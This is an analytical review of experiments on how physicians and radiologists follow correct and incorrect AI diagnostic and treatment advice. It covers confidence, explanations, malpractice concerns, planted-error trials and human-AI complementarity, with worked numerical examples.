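Gaube and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each shown with a short clinical description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. In both groups, doctors were more confident in their final diagnosis when it was correct, and less confident when they had relied on wrong advice. They could therefore have treated low confidence as a reason to look at the X-ray again.

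Confidence is a less useful guide for people who misjudge their own ability. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which participants who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. In a study by Kovach and colleagues, many of the lay people who judged faces also seemed more confident than their accuracy justified.

Experts can spot wrong advice more easily. Gaube and colleagues asked the doctors to rate the quality of each suggestion, and radiologists lowered their ratings for wrong suggestions about two and a half times as much as the other physicians did. Still, 27.5% of radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, compared with 41.7% of the other physicians. 28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the others were right both times.

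Gaube and colleagues describe the doctors who were wrong both times they received wrong advice as "susceptible" and report wide variation between individuals. Two wrong suggestions per doctor are too few to show such variation. Judging by the percentages, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about half of the readings with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled each time, a quarter would be wrong twice and a quarter right twice, which is close to what happened.

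Experience only partly protects people from following wrong predictions. Roy and colleagues summarise a mammography experiment in which the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. They also cite a study of older detection software that raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six strongest by 14.5 points. Experts are better at recognising a wrong prediction, but they also make more correct judgements that a wrong prediction could change.

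### The explanation

An explanation could expose a mistake. If the software draws a box around a rib and labels it pneumonia, a doctor can see that the prediction has no basis. But if the box is around a real shadow that is actually an old scar, the explanation may only make a wrong prediction more convincing.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) made this concern prominent. In its experiments, people and a model of similar accuracy did better together than either did alone, but explaining the model's predictions didn't improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a prediction whether it was right or wrong.

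Later medical experiments do not consistently find that explanations make people more likely to accept a suggestion. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors were not significantly more likely to follow a prescribing suggestion when it came with an explanation. The suggestion alone may have already persuaded most of the doctors who could be persuaded, or the explanation may have been too basic. Several participants said that the factors it listed as important made no physiological sense. The paper also cites a study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

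Gaube's group got a more favourable result in a study of chest X-rays that had marks showing the finding. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal and emergency medicine physicians diagnosed significantly better with the marks, while radiologists improved only slightly. But the paper's title, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, indicates that this result is about correct advice. Anything that persuades doctors to accept correct advice makes them more accurate, so the result doesn't show that the marks would help them notice when the advice is wrong.

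Explanations are more useful when people can compare them with the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could see an AI's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. One participant said they trusted the system less when its decision contradicted the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same correlations and apparently the same experiment, adds that participants also reported taking logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign of an unreliable verdict. Participants' general trust in the system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

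*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, published up to 2025, that distinguished appropriate from inappropriate reliance on AI. Attempts to improve people's reliance worked in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the results don't establish how explanations affect doctors. They do suggest that the finding of Bansal and colleagues was too pessimistic as a general rule, although adding an explanation can't be assumed to help.

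### Whether the advice comes from a person or a machine

The source of advice is informative if one source is right more often than another. In their experiment, Gaube and colleagues used only advice written by human experts, but told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Any effect of the label would therefore be unrelated to the quality of the advice.

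Radiologists rated suggestions as lower in quality when they were labelled as coming from an AI, but the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Doctors were far less accurate when a suggestion was wrong than when it was right, whichever source the label named. Radiologists evidently followed suggestions labelled as AI about as often as the others, despite rating them lower.

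Every doctor saw a suggestion from the start, so the experiment can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses they would have made without one, which means it can't measure over-reliance in the narrow sense. It does show that people's opinions of a source are a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a similar gap between what people think of advisers and whom they follow, but people in that study preferred the AI. Attitudes to AI advice may have changed since 2021, or lay people may never have shared the radiologists' doubts. Either way, the label wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

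### How much work it takes to check

Checking a prediction takes time and usually turns up no mistake. Based on the Mardin figures, a doctor who reread every X-ray would find one software mistake she could correct in every twelve X-rays. She would also disagree with the software more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Time pressure makes people check less. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people had either 10 or 25 seconds per decision, and those with 25 seconds disagreed more often with incorrect AI predictions. This is better than disagreeing more with all predictions, but the extra time helped only because people could find the mistakes by looking.

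Some mistakes are harder to find. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice was particularly harmful in two cases with an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things. In another difficult case, the doctor had to adjust the contrast and magnify the image to reach the right diagnosis.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found people over-rely on a model more when tasks are harder. The paper's own experiment suggests that a more convenient format won't solve this problem. In the experiment, 134 industrial decision-makers used either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts to answer questions about production data. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding, but less so as the tasks became more complex, and neither format made people consistently more accurate. The chatbot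 saved people some of the effort of finding information, but they still had to work to check an answer.

Difficulty is therefore an ambiguous cue, because in a hard case the model may well be wrong, but the doctor may be wrong too. She mainly learns from the difficulty that she is unlikely to be able to tell from a quick look which of them to believe.

### Who will be blamed

A doctor may also consider what would happen if she overruled the software and the patient came to harm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an abnormality in the chest.

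In the brain-bleed case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Information about the software's mistakes made jurors more lenient toward the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the software's negative results were wrong lowered the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

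Fear of this kind of judgement can change the decision even if the doctor reasons perfectly about the disease. Suppose a doctor counts a missed pneumonia as four times as bad as a needless prescription, so she treats when the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. After a positive prediction she puts the chance at 11%, so she should override the prediction. But if the prospect of a lawsuit makes her count a miss as nine times as bad, her threshold falls to 10% and she prescribes to protect herself, although her estimate is still 11%.

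Jurors may judge treatment recommendations in a similar way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), which analysed answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system. The recommended dose was either standard or nonstandard. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

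Rearranging the American ratings by the dose the patient actually received shows how much the AI's backing was worth.

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The same treatment seemed 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI recommended it, whatever the dose. This difference is modest, about a quarter of the spread between individual ratings. The German physicians, whose colleagues advise courts in malpractice cases, also rated a doctor higher for accepting a standard recommendation (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31). Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would deter doctors from following AI. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that it need not, which confirms the 2021 result and extends it to Germany.

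A hospital may be able to reduce how much jurors blame a radiologist for disagreeing with the AI by having him read the scan twice. Bernstein's group later gave 282 mock jurors another case of a missed brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault if he had read the scan once, compared with 53% if he had read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. All these verdicts come from people who read short case descriptions online, without hearing from lawyers or witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

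Fear of being sued is common among radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could later see which ones the radiologist had overruled. The surveys don't show how often this fear makes a radiologist follow a prediction that she believes is wrong.

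### Predicting who will follow

Some researchers have tried to combine several cues in a formula that predicts a person's decision. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) treat a model's prediction as a nudge that temporarily changes how much weight someone gives to the facts of a case.

They had lay people decide whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age, body mass index and blood glucose. In their formula, the probability that someone will say "diabetes" after seeing a prediction is

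$$p = \sigma\big((w + s\,c\,\delta)\cdot x\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ contains the six facts, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ contains the weights the person would give them unaided. The sign $s$ is +1 if the model predicts diabetes and −1 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the model's confidence score. The nudge $\delta$ is how far the person shifts her weights towards a prediction. It is negative if she tends to go against the AI. The formula predicts "diabetes" when $p$ is above one half. Nobody can observe $w$ directly, so Li, Lu and Yin average over the weights that fit how people decide without AI.

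For example, suppose the six facts add up to −0.8 for someone working alone, which gives a 31% chance that she says "diabetes", and her nudge adds up to 1. If the model predicts diabetes with 90% confidence, the total becomes −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 and the chance rises to 52%, so the formula predicts that she will follow the model. With 60% confidence, the total is −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the formula predicts that she will keep her own answer.

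When people decided before seeing the prediction, Li, Lu and Yin's formula used one nudge for predictions that agreed with the first answer and another for predictions that contradicted it. For people who saw only an explanation, the formula instead gave extra weight to the facts the explanation highlighted.

In the experiment, 202 participants each judged 30 patients. The AI was right 87% of the time. Li, Lu and Yin estimated how the AI nudged each person from half of that person's decisions, then used the estimate to predict the other half.

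| Form of help | Nudge formula: decisions predicted correctly | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score from the start | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Prediction after a first answer | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Explanation without a prediction | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The gains are small, and the formula did slightly worse than an ordinary statistical method when people saw only an explanation. Many cases were also easy to predict. People often agree with an accurate model anyway, so a formula can predict their final decision correctly even if it doesn't capture how they settle disagreements with the model. For people who answered first, a natural comparison would be a rule predicting that they never change their answer, but Li, Lu and Yin don't report one.

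The formula includes the case, the person's leaning, the prediction and the confidence score, but not whether the prediction is right. It can therefore match people's behaviour without assuming that they recognise mistakes, except when the facts of the case or the score reveal them. When people saw the prediction from the start, it nudged those who did well on a short test of reflective thinking more than it nudged intuitive thinkers. Li, Lu and Yin suggest that the reflective thinkers may have noticed how accurate the AI was, so being easily influenced wasn't necessarily careless.

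### Which cues to trust

None of these experiments compared all seven cues, so this ranking is partly a judgement. Agreement between the model and the doctor comes first, provided the model didn't know the doctor's opinion. When they disagree, the best cue is a confidence score that varies from case to case and matches how often the model is right. The doctor's own confidence comes next, because people are surer when they are right but often misjudge how sure to be. It deserves more weight if she is an expert.

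An explanation ranks fourth. It can reveal a mistake if it points to something the doctor can check on the X-ray, but otherwise it may only make the prediction more persuasive. The difficulty of checking ranks fifth because it makes both the doctor and the model more likely to be wrong, without showing which one is. The label saying whether the advice came from a human or an AI ranks sixth. It would help if she knew that one source was more accurate, but Gaube and colleagues found that doctors' opinions of the source had little to do with their accuracy. Blame ranks last because the threat of a lawsuit is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

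## What doctors do with correct and incorrect predictions

A doctor can weigh all these cues sensibly and still follow some wrong predictions. Finding out how many takes a careful experiment, because her final decision doesn't show what she would have decided without the software.

### Why agreement is not reliance

Researchers sometimes count a doctor's agreement with a prediction as a sign of the AI's influence, but the doctor may have reached the same answer alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This count is likely too high, because some residents would probably have made the same mistake without the AI, especially on a difficult image.

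Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the doctor for her diagnosis before and after she sees the prediction. Suppose she does this for 100 patients who may have pneumonia.

| First answer and prediction | Cases | She switches to the model's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | – | 60 |
| Only the model right | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
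| Neither right | 5 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 81 |

She would have got 70 right on her own, and the model gets 85. With the model's prediction, she gets 81. She would have got 95 if she had sided with whichever of them was right every time they disagreed.

Her final answer matches the model's in 84 cases. They agreed on 65 from the start, and she switched to the model's answer in the other 19, so the 84% agreement rate overstates how often she followed the model. Her final answers also match 9 of the model's 15 wrong predictions, but in five of those nine cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the prediction.

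Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for describing what she did, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also uses. One is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrects when the prediction is right, and the other is the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the prediction is wrong:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.6 \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

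Both ratios would be 1 for a doctor who always chose correctly. The doctor in this example has equal ratios, but she lost ten right answers by rejecting right predictions and only four by accepting wrong ones. Even if she had rejected all ten wrong predictions, she would only have matched the model's accuracy.

She had some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. If she had chosen her 19 switches at random from the 35 disagreements, she could have expected about 78 right answers, about three fewer than she got.

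Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. A doctor who looks at an X-ray twice may change her mind without any prediction, so a before-and-after experiment ideally includes a group that looks again without one. Long use of a system may also change people's first answers, so that they no longer match what people would have said if they had never used it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes this possibility in an experiment in which 46 lay people repeatedly used an AI to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart.

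Researchers can instead show predictions to one randomly chosen group of doctors and not to another. The difference in accuracy between the groups is the average effect of the predictions. This design can't show which answers a particular doctor changed, so a difference of zero could mean that nobody used the predictions or that gains and losses cancelled out.

### Doctors who get good advice

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the before-and-after method with 50 US physicians. The physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and whose heart trace showed a subtle abnormality. They answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each of the first two answers, they read a response that GPT-4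 had written in advance, and after the other two, they could question ChatGPT themselves. They could then change their answers.

Scores rose from 47% to 65% among the half of physicians who saw a white man as the patient, and from 63% to 80% among the half who saw a Black woman. Across both groups, this was a net gain of about 35 right answers out of 200. Much of the gain came from the first question. At first, only 12% chose the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days.

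These physicians were willing to change their minds, but the study used only one patient case, and no group answered twice without advice. GPT-4 also got a written description of the abnormality on the heart trace, which the physicians had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gain, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without that finding.

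The quality of the advice varied more than the physicians' willingness to follow it. When Goh and colleagues tried the same prompts on the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had originally made.

A larger experiment from the hospital in Mardin also used only good advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Half of the patients had a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. The doctors first said whether they saw one, then looked at the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

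On the X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the software's alert, they chose a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%). That is close to the 60% in the made-up count, but a doctor can order a scan without believing the software. The change of question may also have mattered, since CT orders rose by 5.7 percentage points even for patients without a pneumothorax, where the software had marked nothing.

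Every prediction in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who followed the software without looking at the X-ray would have got every case right. The result shows how many missed cases an alert could help doctors catch, but not how many false alarms the same doctors would have accepted.

### Doctors who get planted errors

A good model makes too few mistakes to study in a small experiment, so researchers often plant them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did this in the mammography experiment where experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the experiment and gives the share of correct ratings at each level of experience. The last column expresses each share as a number out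 of the 12 planted errors.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right answers out of 12 despite the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The radiologists didn't rate the same mammograms without suggestions, and some of them would have misjudged some of the 12 anyway, so over-reliance can't explain the whole drop. Also, nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, compared with about 11% of the software's consolidation results in Mardin. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much harm a real product would do over a year.

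*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) provides the missing comparison with unaided reading, on a small scale. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans with and without an AI's marks. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Because the readers also worked without the AI, the drop among inexperienced readers can be attributed to the marks. The same pattern by experience appeared in the mammography experiment, which makes it more credible, but this experiment had only a few readers at each level.

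Another experiment, a simulation with 223 health professionals, compared correct and incorrect advice with no advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which cites it, correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made decisions significantly less accurate than unaided ones. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

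### Which radiologists gain

Data from 140 of the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested give little support for using experience to decide which radiologists see predictions. A hospital might want to do this if experience protects radiologists from wrong predictions.

The radiologists gave probabilities for 15 findings on each X-ray, so their error can be measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing the predictions made one radiologist's average error 1.3 points larger and another's 1.4 points smaller, with everyone else in between. The effects were modest, since unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. They were larger for some common findings. When radiologists judged whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

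Radiologists' years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and unaided accuracy did not predict who would benefit from seeing the model's predictions. Those who were more accurate without the predictions mostly remained more accurate with them.

Measuring radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases can wrongly suggest that weak readers gain the most. A radiologist who has bad luck on 30 unaided cases will probably do better when she reads them again, whether or not she sees a prediction, so her bad luck looks like a benefit of AI. The correlation between low unaided skill and improvement was strong in the data when the same cases served both purposes, but it was no longer statistically significant when separate sets were used.

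These findings don't necessarily contradict the mammography experiment. An experienced radiologist may reject more wrong predictions than a beginner but also have less to learn from correct ones, so their average gains could be the same.

The size of the model's error mattered more than who the radiologist was. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings involved errors that large, compared with about 176,000 within 20 points, so the average effect stayed small. Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount.

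For consolidation and bacterial pneumonia, however, radiologists gained more when the model was less accurate. The cases a model gets wrong differ in other ways from those it gets right, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a wrong prediction the way deliberately planted errors can.

### Physicians with a chatbot

X-ray software shows its prediction whether or not the doctor wants it, but she has to ask a chatbot for one, and the answer depends on how she asks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a chatbot helps with diagnosis. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites, and a random half could also use GPT-4.

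For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored these answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

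Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and the model alone scored 92%, but the trial doesn't establish that the physicians ignored good advice. They didn't record answers before consulting the model, and they may never have seen the advice that would have scored 92%. To test the model alone, the researchers refined a prompt through several versions and entered the complete case. The physicians got no such prompt, and nine of the 25 had used a language model at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting could explain part of the difference.

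The scoring may also have contributed, because it gives credit for a complete list of findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can write in seconds and a busy physician may not bother to write. The model's score came from only three runs through the six cases, so its advantage over physicians without access is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

In a later trial on treatment decisions and risk, which Goh and colleagues summarize in their 2025 paper, physicians with access to a language model did significantly better than those without it, but no better than the model alone. Access can help, so the result of the 2024 trial is not a general finding about chatbots and doctors.

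### Suggestions that the doctor never saw

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated agreement with a model from reliance on it without asking physicians for a first answer. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each spoke with 20 simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. An assistant, also built on GPT-4o, listened to each conversation. In 140 consultations it displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120 it still produced diagnoses, but the physician couldn't see them.

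The researchers could then compare how often physicians' first diagnoses matched the assistant's when they had and hadn't seen its suggestions. The figures below for right suggestions are calculated from the published counts, assuming that every suggestion not classed as wrong was right.

| Assistant's suggestion | Matches when shown | Matches when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
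| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time after seeing it and 40% of the time without seeing it. The first column alone therefore doesn't show how often the suggestion led them to the wrong diagnosis. They could agree with the assistant without seeing its suggestion because it had only the information that their questions brought out. A physician who pursued the wrong disease could lead the assistant to it too.

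The remaining difference is 17 percentage points after adjustment, but it could be due to chance, since the interval runs from −3 to 37. Showing a right suggestion raised the match rate by about 18 points. The experiment is too small to be sure, but if these estimates are accurate, physicians moved towards wrong suggestions about as readily as towards right ones, and did better overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

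The physicians did better overall with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first diagnosis was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant, and physicians using it did not do detectably better than the assistant alone.

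This result looks more encouraging than the 2024 trial, but physicians in the comparison condition couldn't look anything up, which makes it easier for any aid to help. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Gains were largest in the hardest cases and among the weakest physicians. Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty and ability by results in the same unassisted consultations they used as the comparison, so luck could have produced some of that pattern, as in the data on radiologists. They treat these two results as exploratory.

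### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of language models might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put errors into three of the six.

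Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that contained one. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

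Training evidently didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. We can't tell whether it made them more resistant, because no untrained group took part. We also don't know how much of the 28-point gap was harm from the bad advice, because the comparison group got good advice. Physicians who got no advice on those three cases might also have scored well below 84.9%.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, used a newer model and tested a possible remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average of scores from three language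 models of different families.

Physicians who had the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings varied from case to case and didn't come only from the model whose advice the physicians were judging. The overall score can't show whether the ratings led physicians to reject more wrong recommendations or accept more right ones. Other models may also detect errors that researchers insert more easily than errors that several models would make on their own.

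### Advice that changes a decision without being followed

The count of 100 cases assumes that a doctor either switches to the model's answer or keeps her own, which are her only choices on a yes-or-no question. But treatment decisions often have more than two options, and a doctor can move towards the model's advice without adopting it.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors treat the low pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The AI in this study gave advice on treatment rather than predicting a diagnosis.

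The AI compared each patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under 12 treatment combinations, arranged in a grid of four choices for fluid and three for vasopressors. If it recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a doctor who gives the fluid and adds one vasopressor has chosen a plan next to the recommended one, but in a simple count she would be listed as overriding the advice.

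In records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations seemed better overall than what the original doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six complex cases for their experiment. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output, and the top-rated treatments for each patient counted as optimal. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

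| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendations themselves, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They also did about nine points better than unaided physicians, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

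Physicians who saw the recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. They were more selective about neighbouring plans. When the advice was good, they chose a neighbouring plan less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% compared with 48.7%). When the advice was poor, they seemed to choose one more often (38.8% compared with 25.5%), although that increase alone wasn't statistically significant.

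Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They say a physician who disagrees with a recommendation reconsiders the case, then moves partway towards the recommendation. One participant wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." This explanation is plausible but not well established, because only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case.

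A physician who ignored the AI and reasoned well could also choose a plan near its recommendation. When the advice was poor, the best treatments tended to be next to the recommended one, and unaided physicians chose those neighbouring plans a quarter of the time. The strongest evidence for adaptation is the difference between groups, since physicians who saw a recommendation shifted in opposite directions depending on how good it was.

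If the finding holds up, a model with poor recommendations could still improve decisions by making doctors look again. A hospital would miss this if it tested only the model's accuracy or counted only how often doctors accepted the advice. But the three forms of advice came from the same model and only one seemed to help, so a hospital can't assume that bad advice will help in this way.

### Better than the better of the two

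The largest summary of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

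When people were more accurate than the AI, people and the AI together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to lower its performance. Losses were typical of tasks in which people had to decide between options, as a doctor does with a prediction.

The made-up doctor fits this description, getting 81 answers right with the model's help, compared with 70 alone and 85 for the model. The physicians in the trial of treatment decisions also fit it. The sepsis physicians, who were better than their AI in complex cases, may be an example of the more favourable situation.

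Predictions can be useful even when doctors who see them do worse than the model alone. A hospital that won't let software diagnose patients by itself has to choose between doctors with predictions and doctors without them, so the relevant gain is from 70 to 81. In a Swedish mammography trial with more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial shows a large practical benefit, but it didn't test complementarity because it didn't include the AI working alone.

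### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their figures for a model's accuracy on its own are out of date. Doctors' reactions to wrong suggestions may have changed much less. In the planted-error experiments, researchers chose the wrong advice, so a better model wouldn't have protected the doctors from it. Physicians also gained from accuracy ratings in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1, which suggests that they still had trouble telling its altered advice from its sound advice.

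A more accurate model changes how often a doctor sees each kind of prediction. Suppose a newer model gets 95 of the 100 cases right instead of 85, while the doctor still gets 70 right alone. Both are right on 68 cases, only the doctor on 2, only the model on 27, and neither on 3. If she reacts to right and wrong predictions exactly as before, she switches to the model's answer on about 16 of the 27 cases where only the model is right and about 1 of the 2 where only she is right.

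With the better model, she then gets about 85 right, up from 81, but the model's lead over her grows from 4 right answers to almost 10. She now loses less than one right answer to over-reliance and about eleven to under-reliance. To narrow that gap, she would have to follow the model more often, and the experiments with planted errors give a reason to worry about how she would then treat its remaining mistakes.

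## How following changes with experience

A doctor who sees a model's predictions every working day soon forms a general policy instead of judging each one from scratch. For example, she may trust the model about large pneumonias but check its predictions when the patient has old scars. She bases this policy on what she has been told about the model's accuracy, the mistakes she has noticed, and what she later hears about her patients.

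### Stated and observed accuracy

An ideal reasoner could treat the stated accuracy as a number of cases she has already seen. If $a$ is the stated accuracy, $m$ the number of cases she thinks it is worth, and $k$ the number of right predictions among the $n$ she has checked herself, then

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{m\,a + k}{m + n}$$

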